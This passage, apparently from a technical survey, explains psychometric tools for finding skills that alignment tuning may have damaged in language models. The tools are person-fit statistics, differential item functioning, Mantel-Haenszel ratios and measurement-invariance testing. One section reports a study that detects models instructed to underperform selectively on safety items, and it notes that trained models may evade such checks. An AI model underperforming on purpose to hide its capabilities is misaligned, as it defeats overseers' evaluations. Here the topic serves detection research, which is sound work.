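l<sub>z</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (Y<sub>j</sub> − P<sub>j</sub>) ln(P<sub>j</sub> / (1 − P<sub>j</sub>)) / √(Σ<sub>j</sub> P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>) [ln(P<sub>j</sub> / (1 − P<sub>j</sub>))]²)

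Failing an item the model had a 95 percent chance of passing lowers the numerator of l<sub>z</sub> by 2.8, while failing one with a 50 percent chance has no effect. A strongly negative l<sub>z</sub> means that the model fails easy items and passes hard ones more often than expected for its ability.

Whether this reveals a hidden loss depends on the difficulty of the affected items. Suppose that half the items in the invented benchmark are easy, with a 90 percent chance of a pass, and half are hard, with a 50 percent chance, both inside and outside the skill group. Under the Rasch model, the estimated ability does not change. If all 20 passes lost in the skill group were on easy items and all 20 gained elsewhere were on hard ones, l<sub>z</sub> would fall from 0 to about −3, which is a clear warning. If the losses and gains were split evenly between easy and hard items, l<sub>z</sub> would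 stay at 0. The statistic does not take into account which items need the skill, so it detects the loss only when passes shift from easy items to hard ones.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on deliberate changes in behaviour. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either throughout a safety test or only on certain items, and set the threshold so that it would falsely flag 10 percent of unmodified models. The statistic flagged 57 of the 61 runs with the instruction on certain items, but only 11 of the 31 with it throughout the test.

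The opposite was true of estimated ability, which changed by a median of 1.69 units under uniform caution but only 0.24 to 0.35 under selective caution. Comparing the model's ability with its earlier ability, using 40 items, caught 84 percent of the uniform runs. Using both methods together caught at least 94 percent of each kind of run. A developer looking for losses should therefore examine both measures, since a general decline shows up mainly in estimated ability and a confined one may show up only in the pattern of answers.

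This is only indirect evidence about alignment training. The instructions changed how willing the models were to answer, whereas tuning changes their weights and may leave a skill partly intact. The researchers also note that models trained to behave differently might be harder to detect than models only instructed to do so.

The l<sub>z</sub> statistic does not follow a standard normal distribution when ability is itself an estimate, even if the answers fit the item response model. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) cites a 2001 proof of this and notes that many users have assumed otherwise. Unusual answer patterns are also more common among weak models. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of medical exam questions, found that person-fit values varied much more at low ability. A model that has become weaker in all skills might therefore be flagged even if it has lost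 no particular one. For a matched pair, it makes sense to compare the tuned model's l<sub>z</sub> with values from repeated runs of the untuned model rather than with a fixed cutoff.

### Calibration with few or closely related models

Human exams often have thousands of test takers, while an AI benchmark may have thousands of items and only a few dozen models. The models also tend to form clusters, because many are variants of the same few originals. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined how these conditions affect the estimates. They simulated answers using realistic item properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks, then checked how well four estimation methods recovered the values used in the simulation.

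Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes produced unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. These conditions are common in AI evaluation, so researchers can't assume that an IRT analysis is sound just because the software returned an answer.

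*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding items made estimates of ability more accurate but generally did little to improve estimates of item properties. The accuracy of those estimates depends on the number of models. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 2/√n with n models, even if their abilities are known exactly. This minimum is 0.58 with 12 models, 0.20 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of one.

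Two studies have nevertheless calibrated items on only 12 models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated four properties for each of 41,871 items. The fourth is a ceiling on how often even the best models pass. With 12 right-or-wrong answers per item, they had only three answers for each property they estimated. Their neural network predicted 80 percent of held-out answers, compared with about 72 percent for conventional methods. The item properties stayed similar when they refitted the model to subsets of the items. But they used the same 12 models each time, so this does not show that another 12 would give similar results.

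*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) has a better case for using 12 models. They were chosen to span a wide range of capability, the data were success rates instead of single answers, and the goal was to estimate difficulty. Diagnostics suggested that 12 models were enough for stable estimates. However, difficulty is the easiest property to estimate, and the weighted totals described above also depend on discrimination.

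Discrimination is much less stable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves and calibrated the items on each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28 percent of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, and 38 percent on HarmBench. Their high estimates were mostly due to chance, much like the largest drop found by searching many skill groups. Adding prior assumptions that made extreme values less likely raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent.

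Assumptions about how abilities are distributed also affect the estimates. In simulations with two clusters of test takers, *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021) obtained better estimates of both items and abilities by letting the data determine the shape of the distribution, though percentile ranks changed little. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) assumes no particular shape and gives each model one ability per subject area.

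When Paquin and Jain calibrated MMLU separately on two random halves of their 1,000 models, the two sets of item difficulties had a correlation of 0.992. But the 1,000 entries included only 869 distinct checkpoints, from 50 combinations of model family and size, so each half contained close relatives of models in the other. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how difficult the items would be for an unfamiliar family. Keeping each family within one half would be a stricter test.

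Calibration errors do less harm to a matched pair than to a leaderboard, because both models in the pair are scored against the same item properties. Under the Rasch model, a wrong difficulty can't reverse their order, because the one with more right answers always gets the higher ability estimate, but under the two-parameter model a wrong discrimination can reverse it. Calibration errors can also distort person-fit, because if an item is wrongly labelled as easy, every failure on it looks suspicious. The untuned model provides a check, since it answers the same mislabelled items and any misfit they cause should appear in its results as well. The developer should also leave both models out of the calibration, so that the loss being measured doesn't influence the scale.

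## Can differential item functioning find the skills that tuning damaged?

Person-fit statistics can show that a tuned model fails items it should pass, but they can't show that those items need the same skill. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) when test takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of passing it. Psychometricians use DIF to check exams for unfair questions. To look for damage from tuning, a researcher can treat models before tuning as one group and models after tuning as the other.

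### Comparing test takers of equal ability

If boys do better than girls on a mathematics question, the question may be unfair, or the boys who took the exam may know more mathematics. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call the overall difference "impact" and distinguish it from differential item functioning (DIF), which is a difference between comparable members of the two groups. By convention, the focal group is the one that the question might disadvantage, and the reference group is the other.

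Stata's *DIF*, a statistical software manual, gives the example of a question that people of average ability answer correctly 73 percent of the time if they are in the reference group but only 50 percent if they are in the focal group. That gap is one logit, the unit of log odds, and equals one unit of ability under the Rasch model.

*Differential Item Functioning*, a tutorial by Briggs, works through a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. The male students did better by 7.6 percentage points on question 8 and by 11.4 points on question 20. Among students with similar total scores, the gap on question 8 was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant, but the gap on question 20 remained large. Question 20 therefore shows differential item functioning (DIF). People who know the subject would still need to read the question to judge whether it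 is unfair.

### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

*Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applies a method from studies of disease to exam questions. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the method in 1959. The researcher sorts test takers into bands by total score, compares how two groups answered a question within each band, and combines the comparisons into one odds ratio.

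Here is an invented example for one chemistry item, with 100 untuned and 100 tuned models.

| Ability band | Untuned: passed / failed | Tuned: passed / failed | Untuned pass rate (%) | Tuned pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 / 32 | 4 / 16 | 33 | 20 |
| Middle | 18 / 9 | 10 / 10 | 67 | 50 |
| High | 20 / 5 | 40 / 20 | 80 | 67 |
| All models | 54 / 46 | 54 / 46 | 54 | 54 |

Both groups pass the item 54 percent of the time, so their overall pass rates show no difference. But within every score band, the tuned models pass it less often. The overall rates match because tuning has improved many of the models on the rest of the benchmark and moved them into higher bands, where models usually pass this item more often.

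For band s, let A<sub>s</sub> and B<sub>s</sub> be the numbers of untuned models that passed and failed, C<sub>s</sub> and D<sub>s</sub> the same numbers for tuned models, and N<sub>s</sub> the total. The combined odds ratio is

α<sub>MH</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> (A<sub>s</sub>D<sub>s</sub> / N<sub>s</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> (B<sub>s</sub>C<sub>s</sub> / N<sub>s</sub>)

In the example, the ratio is 12.30 / 6.15, or 2, so an untuned model has twice the odds of passing as a tuned model of similar ability. With no DIF, the ratio would be close to 1.

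Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, converts the ratio to its delta scale:

Δ<sub>MH</sub> = −2.35 ln(α<sub>MH</sub>)

A negative value means the item is harder for the focal group. ETS calls DIF negligible if the size of delta is below 1, moderate from 1 to 1.5, and large above 1.5. If untuned models of some ability pass an item 70 percent of the time, DIF becomes moderate when tuned models of the same ability pass it about 60 percent of the time, and large when they pass it about 55 percent of the time. The chemistry item has large DIF, with a delta of −1.63, while question 20 in Briggs's test had moderate DIF, with a delta of −1.45.

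A large delta can still arise by chance. Even with 100 models in each group, the chemistry item is only borderline significant, with a p-value of 0.046, or 0.067 with the usual correction for small counts. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the ETS rule for flagging large DIF often missed it even in large samples.

Matching on total scores could also make an undamaged item look damaged on benchmarks whose items vary widely in discrimination. If the Rasch model holds and an item has no DIF, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is 1 as long as the total includes that item. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) shows that this result does not extend to item response models in general.

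### Logistic regression and losses that depend on ability

Logistic regression predicts the log odds of a pass from ability, without dividing it into bands:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>θ + β<sub>2</sub>G + β<sub>3</sub>θG

G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The researcher fits the formula with ability alone, then adds the group term, then the product of ability and group, and checks whether each addition improves the predictions by more than chance would.

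- If β<sub>2</sub> differs from zero and β<sub>3</sub> does not, the DIF is uniform: the group difference in log odds is the same at every ability.
- If β<sub>3</sub> differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform: the difference changes with ability and may even reverse.

Tuning might produce non-uniform DIF if it made weaker models fail an item that stronger ones still answered correctly. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio can miss this, because opposite differences in different bands cancel. Briggs's question 26, for example, had a delta of −0.23, well within the negligible range, but the logistic test for non-uniform DIF gave a p-value of 0.0001.

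### One matched pair has one test taker per group

A developer with only one matched pair cannot estimate either group's pass rate on an item, let alone its pass rate within each ability band.

The number of models needed for a single item is large. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

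n ≈ 16 p̄(1 − p̄) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two pass rates and p̄ is their average. A fall from 70 to 50 percent gives 16 × 0.24 / 0.04, or 96 models per group. Correcting for a search through 1,000 items would raise this to about 290.

Testing the same models before and after tuning can lower the required sample size, because the researcher can count the items lost and gained within each pair. If some models lose an item and none gains it, about 40 pairs are enough, which is still more than the almost 30 comparisons in Harmon and colleagues' study of forgetting.

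Testing both models in one pair on the item 96 times would show whether that model's chance of passing it had dropped after tuning, but not whether tuning tends to lower that chance in other models.

Pooling pairs answers the broader question only for damage the pairs share. If one developer's tuning harmed chemistry and another's harmed translation, each loss would look smaller in the pooled estimate. Pooling is therefore more useful for studying one tuning recipe applied to many base models than for a developer who wants to know what happened to a particular model.

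### Testing a whole skill group in one pair

A developer with a single pair can gain precision from the number of items. Instead of asking whether one chemistry item became harder, the test asks whether the chemistry items as a group changed differently from the rest:

ln(P<sub>tj</sub> / (1 − P<sub>tj</sub>)) = θ<sub>t</sub> − b<sub>j</sub> + γS<sub>j</sub> + δT<sub>t</sub>S<sub>j</sub>

Here t is the version of the model and j is the item. T is 1 for the tuned version and 0 for the untuned one, and S is 1 for items in the skill group and 0 for the others. The term γ accounts for any strength or weakness the model already had in this skill. The interaction δ is the extra change that came with tuning, and a negative δ means the tuned model did worse on this skill than its results elsewhere would predict.

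Because difficulty cancels out under the Rasch model, the developer can estimate δ from the changed answers alone:

δ = ln(gained<sub>S</sub> / lost<sub>S</sub>) − ln(gained<sub>O</sub> / lost<sub>O</sub>)

where O stands for the other items. The standard error is the square root of the sum of one divided by each of the four counts.

In the earlier invented benchmark, the total stayed at 700 passes while the skill group's pass rate fell from 70 to 50 percent. The expected counts below assume that the answers before and after tuning vary independently.

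| Items | Lost | Gained | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill group (100 items) | 35 | 15 | −0.85 |
| Other items (900) | 175 | 195 | +0.11 |

The interaction is −0.96, with a standard error of 0.33 and a 95 percent interval from −1.59 to −0.32. The aggregate score did not change, but the test gives clear evidence that the skill fell behind.

McNemar's test on the skill group alone would also detect this loss. The interaction is more useful when scores change across the whole benchmark. If tuning lowered scores in every skill group, McNemar's test might detect a loss in each one, whereas δ would show which groups fell further than the rest.

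With 100 items and one answer to each, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of about 0.9 logits, such as a fall in accuracy from 70 to 48 percent. It would often miss a fall from 70 to 60 percent. The developer also has to define the skill groups before looking at the results, and correct for multiple comparisons if there are many groups.

### A loss relative to which items?

DIF always measures an item against other items. Suppose tuning makes every item one logit harder for the model. Its estimated ability drops by one logit, which accounts for all the added failures, so no item shows DIF. Briggs describes the same limit in exams. If every question is biased against a group, the test alone can't distinguish that bias from lower ability.

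Partial damage can mislead in a different way. If 60 percent of the items become one logit harder and the rest do not change, the DIF depends on which items the researcher uses to put the two versions of the model on one scale.

| Items that set the scale | Damaged items (logits) | Untouched items (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| All items, by their mean change | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| The majority, which are the damaged ones | 0 | +1.0 |
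| The untouched items | −1.0 | 0 |

If the mean item sets the scale, the average loss of 0.6 counts as lower ability, so the damaged items appear to lose only 0.4 and the untouched items appear to gain 0.6. Someone who looked only at the DIF results might report that tuning had improved skills it never affected. The gap between the two sets of items is one logit on all three scales, but which items appear to have changed depends on the scale.

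Some statistical methods assume that most items are unaffected and use them as the standard. For example, aiDIF, a software package for checking whether automated essay scoring treats groups differently, can estimate the offset between two scales this way. This works when the damage is limited to a narrow skill, but it would give the wrong answer for the case in the second row of the table.

The items that set the scale are called anchor items. Ideally, they are items that tuning did not affect, but the researcher rarely knows which those are. A common approach is purification:

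1. Estimate ability from all the items.
2. Test each item for DIF.
3. Estimate ability again without letting the flagged items distort it.
4. Repeat until the same items are flagged twice in a row.

In Briggs's example, purification converged after four rounds, with five questions flagged. The estimated gap between male and female students fell from 0.14 to 0.09 standard deviations, so those five questions accounted for more than a third of the original gap.

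Zwick's 2012 review found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF is in one direction but can reduce it when DIF in the two directions balances. Tuning that harms some skills and helps others may resemble the second case. Purification can also select the wrong anchors. With 60 percent of items damaged, the untouched items deviate more from the mean than the damaged ones (0.6 against 0.4), so a procedure may remove the untouched items first and keep the damaged ones as anchors.

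This problem is easier with a matched pair than in exams, because two versions of the same model answered the same items. The developer can see how far each skill group moved, both in absolute terms and relative to the others. In the first row of the table, adding back the 0.6 drop in ability restores the true changes of −1.0 and 0. The developer cannot tell from these numbers what caused a general drop. The cause might be lost knowledge or a new answer format that the scoring software cannot read.

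A claim of damage needs both a negative δ and a fall in the skill's own pass rate. If tuning improved every other item by one logit and left chemistry unchanged, chemistry would show DIF of −1 even though the model had lost nothing.

### A faulty item or a second skill

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied DIF to HarmBench, a safety benchmark of harmful requests, using published results for 81 models on 398 items. A model passed an item only if two language-model judges both gave its response a perfect safety score. The study compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, so it does not measure the effect of tuning, but it shows how much DIF results depend on matching.

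The researchers first matched the models on a single estimate of their tendency to refuse. They simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF, recorded the largest statistic in each set, and used the 95th percentile of those values as the threshold for a flag. They then repeated the analysis within HarmBench's three types of item: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Finally, they matched the models within seven subject areas, such as cybercrime and misinformation.

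| Models matched on | Mantel-Haenszel flags | Logistic regression flags |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all items | 13 | 17 |
| A separate score for each of three item types | 1 | 2 |
| A separate score for each of seven subject areas | 2 | 5 |

In exam design, reviewers examine flagged questions and may find confusing wording or a diagram that helps one group. If each of the 13 items had its own flaw, most of the flags should have remained after the models were matched more precisely. Since 12 disappeared, it is more likely that the single score mixed several tendencies and that the two developers' models had different strengths.

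Copyright requests probably account for much of this. Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mainly on what it memorised, rather than on whether it judges the request harmful. In their three-ability model, copyright correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two abilities, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. This model also predicted held-out answers better than any single-ability version. After they removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved prediction, but by less.

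The drop from 13 flags to one overstates the change. When the researchers gave each item its own 5 percent threshold instead of the stricter joint one, 94 items exceeded it under the single score and 50 within the three item types. Chance would produce about 20. Some differences between the developers' models therefore seem to remain after the finer matching, although they are too small or uncertain for any one item to stand out.

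The single-score matching may also have been poor. The two-parameter model with one ability, from the study's primary family of models, predicted held-out answers much worse than the simpler Rasch model. If the ability estimates came from that two-parameter model, some of the 13 flags may reflect poor matching instead of a second tendency.

Someone looking for damage from tuning wants to find items flagged because they draw on a second skill, not because they are faulty, so the finer matching that removes flags in an exam can remove the evidence. For example, if a developer matches tuned and untuned models on a chemistry score, a general loss of chemistry lowers that score and leaves no DIF on the chemistry items. Stewart and colleagues similarly caution that their scores for each item type may have absorbed real differences between developers.

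It therefore makes sense to match on a broad ability first, then on the suspected skill. Items flagged only in the first analysis suggest a loss across the skill. If items are still flagged in the second, the cause is probably specific to those items, such as an answer key that rejects the tuned model's new way of writing a formula. Testing new items written for the same skill is a stronger check, because a real loss should affect them too, unlike a flaw in the original items.

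The audit also shows that DIF is different from a gap in scores. Closed models passed 77.6 percent of the items and openly available ones 50.7 percent, but no item differed significantly between the two groups after matching. The lack of significant differences is weaker evidence in the comparison of developers, where the groups were much smaller. With groups of 21 and 11 models, a difference on an item that about 60 percent of models pass must be about 50 percentage points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected, even without a correction for testing many items.

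### Do newer models gain extra on hard problems?

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, asked whether recent models have improved on hard problems by more than their general progress predicts. Their formula is close to the skill-group interaction, with release date in the place of tuning and hard problems as the skill group:

ln(P<sub>mi</sub> / (1 − P<sub>mi</sub>)) = θ<sub>m</sub> − b<sub>i</sub> + δ · post<sub>m</sub> · hard<sub>i</sub>

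The term "post" is 1 for models released from September 2024 onwards, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained for long reasoning.

The evaluation organisation METR timed human experts on a set of tasks. On those that take people 15 minutes to an hour, models' success rates rose by 6 percentage points a year before September 2024 and by 37 afterwards, while progress on tasks of under a minute stopped. A Rasch model with one steadily rising ability predicted 38.8 points a year for the longer tasks, so the pattern need not mean that progress moved to harder tasks. A change in ability moves pass rates most on items near 50 percent and least on items that models nearly always pass or fail.

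The same effect can make it look as if tuning damaged some skills more than others when it did not. If tuning lowers a model's ability equally on everything, the skill groups with pass rates near 50 percent will lose the most percentage points.

Meng and colleagues' main test used 66 models and 1,055 competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, fixed that estimate, and then looked for an extra gain on the 350 hard problems. An alternative method fits a statistical model without DIF to all the problems and then examines the remaining errors. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.5 logits, this method recovered only 0.016, because the fitted abilities and item properties absorbed almost the entire effect.

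The extra gain was about 0.40 logits, which would raise a success rate of 18 percent on hard problems to about 25 percent. A Mantel-Haenszel check also favoured the newer models, with an odds ratio of 1.84, or 0.61 logits. The size of the effect depended on which problems served as anchors. Before a small correction for bias, it was 0.72 logits with only easy problems, 0.32 with only medium ones and 0.45 with both.

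It also depended on how sharply hard problems separate strong models from weak ones (their discrimination). Meng and colleagues could not estimate both discrimination and δ from the data, so they calculated δ for several assumed values of discrimination.

| Assumed discrimination of hard problems, relative to the others | Extra gain on hard problems (logits) |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | +1.35 |
| 0.83 | +0.74 |
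| 1.00 | +0.40 |
| About 1.22 | 0 |

They treated equal discrimination as the cautious choice, since their own estimate was 0.83. The result is so sensitive because the newer models were more able overall, by roughly two logits judging from these figures. With a gap that large, a small error in discrimination looks like a substantial extra gain.

This problem affects hidden losses less, because when the average barely moves, the two versions have nearly the same ability on the other items. In the invented benchmark, their abilities differed by 0.11, so an error of 0.2 in the skill group's relative discrimination would change δ by only about 0.02. The choice of anchors matters as much as it did in *CurveShift*, and a developer can check it the same way, by repeating the estimate with different sets of items outside the suspected skill.

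### Related models are not independent test takers

Ordinary DIF tests assume that each test taker provides independent evidence. Language models from one developer often share data, methods and sometimes weights, so they tend to pass and fail the same items. Stewart and colleagues note that this may have inflated the number of flags in their comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

*CurveShift* shows how much the assumption can matter. When Meng and colleagues resampled individual models, the 95 percent interval for the effect was 0.09 to 0.60 logits. When they resampled the 11 model families instead, the interval for the same effect was −0.25 to 0.73 before correction for bias, a range that includes zero. Removing only the OpenAI models reduced the uncorrected estimate from 0.45 to 0.15. The evidence for an extra gain is therefore good for this collection of models but weak for families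 outside it.

Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. If n test takers come in clusters of m, and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Meng and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.5 between older models' repeated attempts at the same hard problem. At that value, 20 runs from each of six models are worth about 11 independent test takers, not 120.

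In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues treated this same number of runs, 120, as artificial students and compared them with real students on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. On one chemistry question, the chatbots were right 98 percent of the time and the students 48 percent. On another, which required interpreting a diagram, the chatbots scored 48 percent and the students 92. Differences this large are unlikely to come from clustering alone, but smaller ones might.

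To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. They concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel method was noisy and preferred logistic regression. Their figures support this only weakly, because Mantel-Haenszel flagged about 3 percent of the entrance exam items across the repeats, and a test at the 5 percent level is expected to produce some false alarms. The two methods also gave opposite directions for all 20 items that both flagged. This seems more likely to be a reversed sign than a real disagreement, because the Mantel-Haenszel results show chatbots doing worse than comparable students on the question they answered correctly 98 percent of the time. More importantly, the random samples consisted of different students, so the check could not reveal false alarms caused by repeated runs of the same chatbot.

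Pooling matched pairs largely cancels each model family's usual strengths, because every family appears both before and after tuning. But the effects of tuning can still be related across families. Ten models tuned on the same safety examples may all lose the same skill because of one flaw in those examples, and that loss would be weak evidence about other tuning data. Resampling whole families, or whole tuning recipes when several families share one, gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty, but the estimate is still unreliable with only a few families or recipes.

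## Does a benchmark measure the same thing before and after tuning?

A DIF test asks whether particular items changed. Measurement invariance is a condition on the whole benchmark: if we know a model's ability, learning whether it is the tuned or the untuned version tells us nothing more about its answers. For every item j,

f(Y<sub>j</sub> | θ, g) = f(Y<sub>j</sub> | θ)

where f is the probability distribution of the answer and g is the version. Cole and Lacey (2023), in *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing*, explain that invariance and DIF are two names for one concept, since an item with DIF is an item on which invariance fails. The names come from different traditions. Researchers who use item response theory usually start with single items, while those who use factor analysis start with the whole test and impose stricter and stricter conditions on it.

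### Same structure, same discriminations, same difficulties

The weakest condition, configural invariance, requires each item to depend on the same abilities in both versions. Suppose a model's answers to questions about viruses depend only on its biology knowledge. If tuning teaches it to refuse some of these questions, its answers will also depend on how readily it refuses. The two scores then measure different things, so the developer cannot treat the difference between them as a change in biology knowledge.

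Metric invariance also requires each item to have the same discrimination in both versions. It would fail if tuning made models answer logic puzzles immediately instead of working them out, so that strong models lost much of their advantage. If a puzzle's discrimination fell from 2 to 0.5, a model with ability one unit above the puzzle's difficulty would go from an 88 percent chance of passing to 62 percent, while a model exactly at that difficulty would stay at 50 percent. Without metric invariance, researchers can't compare how widely abilities vary, or how strongly two abilities correlate, before and after tuning.

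Scalar invariance also requires each item to be equally difficult before and after tuning. Of the ways invariance can fail, breaking this requirement most resembles a hidden capability loss. If tuning made every chemistry item one logit harder, a model with a 73 percent chance of answering such an item correctly would drop to 50 percent, even if its general ability had not changed. Its estimated ability on the whole benchmark would then combine the change in chemistry with any change in everything else.

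Factor analysts also define strict invariance, which requires equal error variances. Right-or-wrong items have no separate error variance, so for most benchmarks the first three conditions are enough.

Only the last of the three failures is easy to study in a single matched pair, by testing whether one skill group became harder relative to the rest. The other two concern how results vary across many models. Cole and Lacey cite simulations in which the full sequence of tests gave acceptable results with 200 to 300 test takers per group, in some cases only under favourable conditions. For language models, that means hundreds of matched pairs, preferably all tuned with the same recipe.

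### How researchers test each level

Each level is a special case of the one before it, because it adds restrictions. Statisticians call such models nested, and they compare them by how well they predict the data. If L is the probability that a fitted model assigns to the observed answers, the test statistic is

χ² = 2 (ln L<sub>free</sub> − ln L<sub>restricted</sub>)

The restricted model always fits a little worse. The researcher rejects the restrictions if the statistic is larger than chance would usually produce for that number of restrictions. Here is an invented example with 20 items and 300 language models, each tested before and after tuning. Each of the last three rows shows a comparison with the model named in the second column.

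| Model | Compared with | ln L | χ² | Restrictions | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same structure | – | −5,210.0 | – | – | – |
| B: A plus same discriminations | A | −5,221.0 | 22 | 19 | 30.1 |
| C: B plus same difficulties | B | −5,246.0 | 50 | 19 | 30.1 |
| D: C, except for four chemistry items | B | −5,229.5 | 17 | 15 | 25.0 |

The test rejects equal difficulties but not equal discriminations. Each step has 19 restrictions instead of 20 because setting the scale uses one. In model C, the tuned models' average ability can change, so a decline that affects every item equally does not count as a failure.

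Model D is an example of partial invariance. It lets the difficulties of the four chemistry items change after tuning and holds the other sixteen constant, which puts both versions on one scale. Cole and Lacey report that estimates of the difference in average ability are generally unbiased when the model accounts for the items that really changed. They find no agreed rule for how many items may change before the comparison stops being valid, though some researchers accept it as long as the changed items are a minority. As with DIF, the comparison depends on the anchor items having really stayed the same.

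A developer looking for damage can learn more from the list of released items in model D than from the corrected ability. Cole and Lacey review simulation studies in which ability estimates correlated above 0.9 with true abilities even though the models put the DIF in the wrong places. An ability estimate can therefore be nearly right even when the analysis misidentifies which items changed.

The search for those items can also go wrong. The factor-analysis tradition starts with few restrictions and adds more, while a common IRT procedure starts by assuming that every item works the same way in both groups, then drops that assumption one item at a time. If several items differ between groups, the second procedure starts from a wrong model, which biases its tests. Cole and Lacey recommend trying at least two search methods and checking whether they agree.

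### Patients before and after treatment

The closest human case comes from medicine, where researchers give patients the same questionnaire before and after treatment. A patient's health may change, but so may their understanding of the questions, which health researchers call response shift. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) illustrates the three forms of response shift with cancer patients who rate their health before and after chemotherapy.

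| Form of response shift | What changes in the statistical model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | An item's intercept, which corresponds to its difficulty | Patients get used to nausea and give it a lower rating in the same state of health |
| Reprioritization | The strength of an item's link to a factor, which corresponds to its discrimination | Anxiety becomes a stronger sign of poor mental health |
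| Reconceptualization | Which factors an item depends on | Patients start to judge relations at work partly by their physical fitness |

Oort (2005), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, proposed a way to separate these shifts from a change in health:

1. Find a factor model that fits the answers on both occasions.
2. Require all the links and intercepts to be equal across occasions. If the fit becomes significantly worse, some response shift has occurred.
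3. Release the equalities one at a time to find which items shifted and how.
4. Compare the average level of each factor across occasions, allowing for the shifts. Oort calls this difference true change.

*Response shift after coronary revascularization* applied these steps to patients treated for blocked heart arteries. Requiring the measurement parameters to be equal before and after treatment worsened the model's fit (χ² = 25.9 for 14 restrictions, p = 0.027). The researchers then released two of the restrictions. After treatment, problems with everyday activities were more strongly linked to physical health. The intercept for energy ratings was lower, which suggests that patients gave low ratings more readily than before. Both effects were small, at 0.12 and 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence for these two changes is weak because their p-values were 0.014 and 0.013, and a Bonferroni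 correction for 14 tests would require values below 0.0036.

A shift after treatment may have another cause. *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* therefore checked whether each shift in three randomised trials also appeared in the untreated control group. For a safety-tuned model, the control could be a copy of the same checkpoint trained on harmless examples.

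The method suits language models in other ways. Both versions answer identical items, and the tuned model has no memory of the earlier test, whereas a patient might. Oort's method was designed for continuous scores, but *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change in discrete variables* extends it to categorical answers, which makes it easier to apply to right-or-wrong items.

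A shift means something different on a benchmark than in patients' ratings of their own symptoms, though. No answer key exists for how bad nausea feels, so a patient can reasonably adopt a new standard. A chemistry item does have a key, and a wrong answer stays wrong even if standards change. Having too few test takers is also a problem, because Oort's method estimates the links between items from differences among many patients.

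Oort's fourth step also has a different purpose from a search for hidden losses. It adjusts for shifts in single items to estimate the true change in health. If tuning damaged one skill, the shift in the items that test that skill is the change the developer wants to find, and the corrected average would leave it out. Verdam and colleagues note that even in medicine, response shift can often be a benefit of treatment rather than a nuisance, for example when patients learn to live with an illness.

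### Can researchers assume that tuned models share a scale?

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue mainly against using human personality and intelligence tests on language models. They reason that when invariance fails between two groups, either the test is flawed or the thing it measures differs between the groups.

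They illustrate this with a personality item about being inventive. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so that trait explained 36 percent of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6 percent. This is limited evidence because the runs came from one model and differed only through random sampling, and they had to leave out 18 of the test's 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. A group of 100 people with nearly identical personalities might also produce low loadings. Sühr and colleagues call it disputable to treat one model as a population.

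Their argument about benchmarks does not depend on that experiment. By their count, MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so fine-tuning on legal material could raise the average substantially without improving the model's general capability. They conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance between models fine-tuned to different degrees on different data.

A tuned model and its predecessor fit this description, so the warning applies to every before-and-after comparison of average scores. However, Sühr and colleagues did not test such a pair, and their argument does not show how often invariance fails or by how much. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and object only to reading the scores as measurements of a general trait.

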